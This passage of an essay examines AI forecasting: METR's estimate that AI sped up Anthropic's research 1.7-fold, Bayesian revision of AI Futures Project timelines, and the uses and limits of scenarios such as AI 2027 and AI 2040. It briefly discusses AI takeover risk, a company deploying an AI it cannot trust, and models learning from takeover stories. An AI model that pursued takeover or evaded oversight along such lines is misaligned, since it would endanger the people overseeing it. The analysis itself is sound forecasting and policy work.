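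The team had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, in August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given a probability of under 4% to an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026.

The team then asked what its August model would predict if the 1.7 figure was correct. The model simulates many possible futures, each with settings drawn at random from ranges the forecasters chose, such as how much AI speeds up research. The team applied Bayes' theorem by counting cases. It discarded every simulated future that did not match the acceleration, then checked when the rest reached the next milestone.

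The milestone was a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. The median date for SAR in the remaining futures was February 2027.

Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, and this moved the date later, even though a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast. The futures that reached 1.7 in November were typically growing even faster, so the second requirement removed many of the fastest-growing ones.

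The authors compared these results with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only futures that match 1.7 | February 2027 |
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to work on, keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the capability index keeps adding more to AI's speed-up of research | July or December 2027 |
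| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Employees' self-reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

After considering all this, every author thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Anthropic's chief executive had called for such a slowdown in September, so the probabilities without that assumption should be somewhat lower.

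### When a result surprises the model

Discarding the futures that don't match an observation is correct only if the model is sound and the observation is accurate. A more surprising observation gives more reason to doubt both.

Suppose the team had been 90% confident in the structure of its model, which gave this result a 4% chance, and had left 10% for the possibility that some other kind of model was right. Suppose also that the other kind would have given the result a 40% chance. Then:

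- the model is right and the result occurs: 90% × 4% = 3.6%
- another kind of model is right and the result occurs: 10% × 40% = 4%

After the result, the team's model is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The February 2027 date then comes from a model that has just lost much of its credibility, and changing the settings can't fix that if the equations are wrong.

One check is how the surviving futures reached 1.7. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. This fits somewhat awkwardly with METR's findings, because employees had told METR that AI contributed mainly as an assistant. Both could be true if AI had good taste but lacked other skills, or if staff had been slow to let it make decisions. But if AI's taste wasn't that good, the model got the right speed for the wrong reason, and its date for SAR would be unreliable.

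Lifland and colleagues recognised the problem. They used simpler methods alongside the filtered model and examined several explanations for why it had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. They also said they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

The observation that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 could be wrong too, because METR estimated the acceleration from test scores and guessed AI's share of it. Suppose METR would have reported something like this 70% of the time if the AI-driven acceleration was at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it was lower. Starting from 4%, the probability that it was at least 1.7 rises only to about 23%. For someone who already distrusted the model and started from 15%, it rises to 55%. Keeping only the futures that match 1.7 treats this probability as 100%.

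### Had the companies already said so?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that others were surprised. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) People inside the companies had been saying publicly that progress was accelerating. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz thinks a large revision now is probably wise, but that needing one means the earlier estimate was a mistake.

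Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagreed. In its documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the acceleration in its index at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's 1.7 includes all causes, so it is different from the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project attributed to AI. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 added little new information.

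The forecasters did use Anthropic's staff survey in August, but they discounted it heavily because companies have reasons to exaggerate and outsiders had learned to be careful with company predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance. But a company that misjudges when its products will transform the world can still measure how fast their test scores are rising. Mowshowitz makes a good case that people should have given the measured speed-ups more weight than the predictions.

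Mowshowitz goes too far in treating a large revision as proof of an earlier mistake. A reader who thought the companies' claims had an even chance of being accurate could reasonably become much more confident in them when an outside investigator with access to internal data agreed. METR also ruled out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute. Its staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes, so they were unlikely to be looking for one.

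Timing complicates the argument for both sides. The under-4% figure comes from forecasts dated 16 August, before the Opus 5.5 documentation came out. If the forecasters had updated on 4 November, they would presumably have given 1.7 a higher chance. Part of the November revision was therefore a delayed response to earlier news. The team calls METR's report the biggest of many influences on its new dates.

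### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to describe what was missing. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company to withhold such evidence while saying that AI may soon double its pace of progress. Both points have merit, but the withheld evidence is no easier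 to assess when the company has a good reason for withholding it.

Readers can see METR's conclusions, how uncertain it was, and how its estimate changes with different methods, but they can't verify the scores of the unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to maintain. Readers also have to trust METR about training compute and AI's share of the acceleration, and they can't see the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted.

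The redactions weaken the evidence less than a clever arguer's selection would, because METR formed its conclusions before Anthropic removed anything. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free use of their models. But METR relied on Anthropic for its data, so readers get testimony about measurements that has passed through two organisations.

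An earlier case shows how much information can be lost before it reaches the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

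### When new data justify a new date

People can judge how far new information should move a forecast only if they know what the forecaster believed beforehand. The AI Futures Project made this possible by publishing dated forecasts in August. In November it could then calculate how unlikely the result was under its model, and nobody could claim to have expected it all along. A reader can get the same benefit by writing down what she expects a report to find before it is published.

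The observation also has to be more likely if the new date is right than if it is wrong, by enough to justify the size of the change. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, so 15% is probably a generous estimate of his chance of one by the end of 2027. To move from 15% to more than 50%, the observation would have to be at least 5.7 times as likely if the new date is right as if it is wrong.

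That seems high for METR's report by itself. If Anthropic was partly catching up and spending more, METR could well have found something similar even if SAR was not close. Lifland had other evidence, including Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks, and he may also have lost confidence in the August model that made SAR look distant. Losing confidence in that model could justify a large change, but the change would come from modelling, as in December 2025, rather than from a measurement.

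Finally, each piece of evidence should count only once. The simpler extrapolations in the November revision nearly all point to 2027, but most draw on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so they are far from independent. Readers of the revision can also count evidence twice. Suppose the reader who was at 10% for superintelligence by 2030 decides that METR's findings are twice as likely if it is coming by then as if it isn't. Her estimate rises to 18%. If she then doubles her odds again because the AI Futures Project has changed its mind, she reaches 31%. But the AI Futures Project did so mainly because of METR's report, which she has already counted. Any increase beyond 18% has to come from what the forecasters added to that report, such as their argument that a 1.7-fold acceleration leads to SAR within about a year.

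## Uses of scenarios that do not depend on their being evidence

A security manager at an AI company can learn something useful from *AI 2027* without coming to think its story more likely. Suppose she puts the chance of spies stealing her company's best model next year at 5%, both before and after reading about the theft of Agent-2. In the story, OpenBrain later closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that its newest model is a file of roughly 10 terabytes, so with those connections closed, a similar theft would take more than three months. She checks and finds that nobody at her company has the authority to close such connections.

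If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, her 5% probability implies an expected loss of $100 million. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $50 million, so she should pay $20 million for it. She got the idea for the precaution from the story, which did not change her 5% estimate.

### What writers say the detail is for

Kokotajlo writes scenarios to make predictions, but in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (Sun, 2025), he also gives reasons for writing them that would hold even if the predictions were poor.

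Writing a scenario year by year raises questions that a summary would skip. For his 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like", Daniel Kokotajlo had to ask what chatbots would say when people asked about the chatbots' feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give a dull official answer, and that customers would then demand more personality. While writing a private scenario at OpenAI, he realised that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to call for regulation.

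His favourite example came from a war game for *AI 2027*, in which players had their AI systems design reliable lie detectors for people. Two rival governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty. The president also used the detectors to test his own side's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Someone drafting a treaty might still want to think about what would happen if AI built such a device, even though the game is no evidence that it ever will.

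Detail also helps people find where they disagree. Kokotajlo describes an exercise in which participants spent three hours writing scenarios, then taped them to a wall in order of speed and walked along it reading them. Two people might find that their stories match for three years, until one has an explosion of AI research and the other a gradual change in the economy. They then know what to argue about and which events would settle it, which they could not have learned by exchanging only their median dates of 2030 and 2045.

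Writing a scenario can expose a hidden assumption. Someone who expects power to pass quickly and peacefully from people to AI systems may try to describe the transfer and find that they can't say who hands over what, or why.

This comparison requires scenarios from both sides, and few people write them. The AI Futures Project held a scenario contest, and Kokotajlo told Sun that it drew about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. He would especially like optimists at AI companies to explain how everything will turn out fine, in at least a tenth of the detail of *AI 2027*.

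### One path through many futures

Some forecasters refuse on principle to write a scenario that follows one dated path. They see the future as a wide spread of possibilities that gets harder to map the further ahead they look, and such a scenario would suggest a definite view of what is likely that they don't have.

Sun asked Kokotajlo whether the format creates "an illusion of certainty". Kokotajlo agreed that "the more claims you add on, the less likely it gets" and described the future as a branching tree. So the two sides largely agree about how uncertain the future is, but disagree about whether a reader who sees one branch will remember the others.

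Some readers have clearly misunderstood Kokotajlo. In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, one told him that he had given everyone a year, or maybe two. When Kokotajlo objected, the reader answered that plenty of other people had made the same mistake.

Readers also can't tell from a story which parts its authors believe. *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo told Sun that the team wasn't confident Vance would even run. The team had asked people in Washington, but nobody knew, so it went with the best guess.

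Another complaint, from critics Sun mentions, is that *AI 2027* obscures how much influence people have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. This is a little unfair, since the story has two endings and a vote decides between them. But only a small committee votes, and hardly anyone outside it affects the outcome.

The complaint is strongest for readers who have some power. *AI 2027* assumes no meaningful regulation of AI, an assumption Kokotajlo calls "reading the tea leaves". A senator who reads this learns what some forecasters expect of the Senate, but she would be mistaken to treat it as a fact she has to plan around, like the speed of a chip.

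### The climate panel's scenarios

Climate researchers had much the same argument about 25 years earlier. In 2000 the United Nations' climate panel published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, based on four storylines about population, wealth and technology, but gave no probabilities for them. The following year it projected warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100, a range that reflected both the choice of scenario and uncertainty about the climate.

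The climatologist Stephen Schneider, in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* (2001), asked experts to give probabilities for climate scenarios. Someone planning for 2100 needs to know whether 5.8°C of warming is a serious prospect or a remote one. He argued that if the experts didn't give probabilities, readers would make their own guesses with less knowledge.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of dangerous warming is 5%, 20%, 40% and 80% under the four storylines. The overall chance then depends on how likely each storyline is:

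| Weights on the four storylines, from mildest to worst | Overall chance of dangerous warming |
|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 24% |
| 25% each | 36% |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 49% |

Treating every scenario as equally likely does not solve the problem either. The panel picked six scenarios to illustrate the set, and three of them came from the same storyline. Equal weights would have given that storyline half the total probability just because it had more versions.

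Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, refused. In *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001), they replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, whereas emissions depend on what societies decide to do, and the twenty-first century will happen only once. They feared that people would mistake experts' numbers for knowledge and overlook how uncertain the future was.

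They were right that a probability for emissions is partly a guess about politics. But a forecaster can make the estimate conditional, for instance on governments adopting no new climate policies. The panel had already left such policies out of its scenarios, which removed the choice that mattered most to its readers. The scenarios still depended on other choices, such as those about family size and energy research, but people routinely estimate probabilities for those. I think Schneider's argument is the stronger one for anyone who has to decide how high to build a sea wall.

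Granger Morgan and David Keith (2008) objected to the storylines themselves in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide*. Drawing on the psychology of judgement, they argued that detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other ways of reaching the same emissions. Users of a few detailed storylines will therefore be too sure that the future lies somewhere among them. This can happen even if nobody thinks of the storylines as predictions, so calling *AI 2027* "one possible future" wouldn't fully protect its readers from this overconfidence.

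### Scenario scrutiny

The senator could use a scenario to test a bill rather than to predict its fate. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and to ask at each step what happens next.

Some proposals turn out to be empty. Someone may make an appealing call for democratic, multinational development of AI with no idea what it would involve. Others stop too early, such as "Beat China", which leaves open what the United States would do with a one-year lead. Retraining programmes helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but they will do little if AI can learn the new jobs as well.

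The team caught a mistake this way. It wanted the United States and China in its scenario to agree on a pause before AI could fully automate coding, but noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. A treaty that neither side can check is flawed whether the chance of a treaty is 50% or 1%, so this use of a scenario doesn't depend on the scenario being likely.

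The team also asks whether every government and company in the story is following its own interests. A commenter on the post objected that American policy under President Trump often doesn't follow American interests. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan may rely on a leader acting irrationally if its author argues that he will. Another commenter pointed out that stories contain unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause a project or overrule a company. The commenter thought many plans fail at that point because nobody has that authority.

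The probability of each scenario matters again when a policy fails in one and works in another. The post's example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the damage they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using an AI it can't trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that decision. The AI Futures Project accepts that the law might do more good if the main danger is people misusing AI.

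Suppose the senator gives a 20% chance to a race like the one in *AI 2027*, where the law achieves nothing. In the other 80% of futures, the law cuts the risk of a serious accident from 10% to 5%, so overall it lowers the risk by four percentage points. If she had tested it only against *AI 2027*, she would have concluded that it was useless. She can use the scenario to find where the law fails, but to judge how much that failure matters she needs the 20%, which has to come from somewhere else.

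The post acknowledges that being concrete can make a writer more confident while he remains confused about the parts he glossed over, and that perhaps the biggest risk is anchoring too much on one scenario. The team still believes that scrutiny reduces confusion more than abstract argument does. It may be right, but it has not tested this.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

The oil company Shell is the usual example of successful scenario planning. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, recount how its planners in the early 1970s prepared a set of futures, including one in which oil producers restricted supply. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through that possibility. However, one company with no comparison group can't show how much the exercise helped. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenario planning counters biases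 as mixed.

Paul Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reported experiments in which scenarios led people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. He suggested that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People are too sure of their own expectations, but they also find detailed stories too believable, so a few stories that contradict those expectations can make people less sure of them. This helps if their original ranges were too narrow. In Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan, the same openness to other outcomes made forecasts worse.

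Later field experiments tested the effect of scenarios on decisions instead of forecasts. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) had practitioners judge long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. The practitioners tended to think better of an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had just considered, and worse of it if it wasn't. Working with several scenarios made them favour more flexible options.

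Choosing flexibility is sensible when the future is uncertain, and it doesn't require believing any one scenario. The first result is less comforting because if a single scenario can change how good an investment looks, whoever chooses the scenario has a good deal of influence over the decision.

W. Larry Gregory, who had run the cable television experiment, later wrote a chapter with Anne Duran for the handbook *Principles of Forecasting* (2001). The chapter, *Scenarios and Acceptance of Forecasts*, reviews how imagining events makes people expect them. Gregory and Duran recommend using scenarios to get people to accept a forecast, but only after the forecaster has made it by some other method.

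Scott Alexander's rewriting of *AI 2027* fits this advice fairly well, since the team had decided what would happen before he made the scenario more engaging. But a technique for winning acceptance works for bad forecasts too, so a reader who accepts a forecast presented this way still has to ask what method produced it.

Producing far more scenarios is one way to make them more useful for planning. Shell's planners, like most workshops, could write only a few. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that works through every sequence of up to five events that its rules allow. Starting from relations among six countries at the beginning of 2021, it produced scenarios in which five of the 15 possible pairs went to war. Three wars broke out among those countries over the next five years, and the scenarios included all three.

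Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time. But the researchers published in 2026, so they knew about the wars when they chose the countries and wrote the rules. The program also doesn't rank its scenarios by likelihood. A government could use the list to check whether it had a plan for each war, but not to decide which to expect.

### When readers change the future

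Publishing a scenario can change the events it describes. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They say "We emphatically are not doing this" because they hope their story won't come true.

Kokotajlo told Sun he worried about AI companies using *AI 2027* to raise money, or to justify cutting corners because a less careful rival might build powerful AI first. But he said the companies would find another excuse without it, and that the public needed to know where AI was heading. He compared keeping quiet to not mentioning a cliff for fear that the bus driver would accelerate.

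Sun also raised the possibility that AI models would learn from stories about AI takeovers in their training data. Kokotajlo thought this would be a silly way for a company to fail. If raccoons are living in a moon rocket, he said, you should take them out, but you also shouldn't get on the rocket. That is a good reason not to trust such a company's AI, but the stories could still do harm because a careless company might build one anyway.

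Readers may also act to prevent what a scenario describes. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), though that doesn't show what he did as a result.

These effects can justify a change in probability. Suppose the reader who reached 18% after METR's report thinks there is a 20% chance that *AI 2027* has made companies race harder, which would raise the probability of superintelligence by 2030 to 23%. She sees a separate 10% chance that it has made governments cautious enough to lower that probability to 8%. The first adds one percentage point on average and the second subtracts one, so she stays at 18%. If she learned that a company had sped up after its directors read the story, she should raise her estimate, because that would be information about the system.

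If a forecast comes true because people believed it, its success doesn't show that it was well reasoned. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money until it does. The person who started the rumour then looks like a good forecaster, despite knowing nothing about the bank's accounts. Conversely, a sound warning can look mistaken because it led people to prevent the disaster. Share prices fell after the Citrini memo, and if the memo caused the trouble it predicted, that trouble would be little evidence that its reasoning was good.

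Anyone grading a scenario should ask whether its readers' actions made its predictions more or less accurate. Their influence matters little for the test scores predicted in *AI 2027*, which companies were already trying to raise, and more for its predictions about what governments would do.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project openly intended its next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, to influence events. The scenario is "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the team considers its plan "plausible enough to aim for". In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the training of new AI models and inspect each other's data centres. Research later resumes openly and at a slower pace, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

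In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander gives two reasons for publishing Plan A, parts of which he wrote. The plan sets a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether the result would be as good. It also gives governments a plan they can use in a crisis, which is when real political change happens, as the economist Milton Friedman argued. For both purposes it makes sense to write persuasively, because the plan is more likely to be carried out if people want it.

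But a recommendation still contains forecasts. *AI 2040* recommends carrying out the plan and predicts its effects, as Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?* One of these predictions is that the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, a figure from the team's own economic model. If the two countries signed a deal because their leaders had read *AI 2040*, that would not make this figure more credible or show that superintelligence had been due in 2030.

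Alexander explains that the authors assumed America would choose wisely, but required every other country to behave believably. Because the American decisions in the story are assumptions rather than forecasts, the story gives readers no reason to expect wise American leadership.

The authors don't expect their plan to happen. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, gives their probability for Plan A "or something like it" as 5% to 20%. Hamamoto reports 3% to 15% for Plan A itself. The first range should be higher because it covers more futures, but the authors may also have changed their minds. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of whether policymakers would adopt the plan.

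### Keeping use and evidence apart

*AI 2040* also describes what might happen if America chose differently, and the team published probabilities for each option. Hamamoto sets out the main ones. The middle column gives Eli Lifland's estimates, assuming America attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five authors.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
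|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and use the lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland puts the chance of a takeover at 72% under Plan D and 25% under Plan A. Giving a separate estimate for each plan answers the complaint that scenarios hide people's choices, and does so better than a single story could. It also does what Sarma and colleagues ask of forecasters, which is to estimate how the outcome would change under different policies. If a campaign could move five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, then on Lifland's figures it would lower the chance of a takeover by 5% × (72% − 25%), or about 2.4 percentage points. Someone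 who disagrees with the 72% can replace it and recalculate.

The probabilities are still opinions, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. But readers can see that Plan A has the longest story and one of the lowest probabilities, which should stop them from judging how likely it is by how much they have read about it.

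Writing several scenarios in similar detail is another safeguard, and governments already do it. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five futures. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test their policies in each. It also says that the real future will contain elements of several. This overlap is fine for testing policies, but it means nobody can give the five futures probabilities that add up to 100%. A forecaster would first have to redefine them so that only one could happen.

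If one policy does best in every scenario, officials can choose it without estimating how likely each scenario is. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends comparing strategies across several futures partly because its author thinks nobody can forecast AI reliably. But usually a policy does well in some futures and badly in others, so officials who decline to weigh those futures deliberately will do it without noticing when they choose a policy.

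The third safeguard is to decide in advance which events would distinguish between the scenarios. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make people reconsider a long timeline: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

The reader can attach numbers to such an indicator. Suppose she gives a 25% chance to a scenario of fast progress and 75% to a slower one. She thinks AI has a 60% chance of automating half of AI research by the end of 2028 if progress is fast, and 15% if it is slower. If AI reaches that level by then, her probability for the fast scenario should rise to 57%. If it doesn't, her probability should fall to about 14%. Writing down both figures now will make it harder for her to explain away the result.

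People can also use an indicator to decide when to act, and the right moment depends on what they are trying to do. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust employment policy in response to job losses they observe, but should base security measures on what AI systems can do. The security manager can't wait for a theft, so she might decide today to close the connections as soon as a test shows that an AI model can break into a network like hers, whatever she thinks of *AI 2027* by then.
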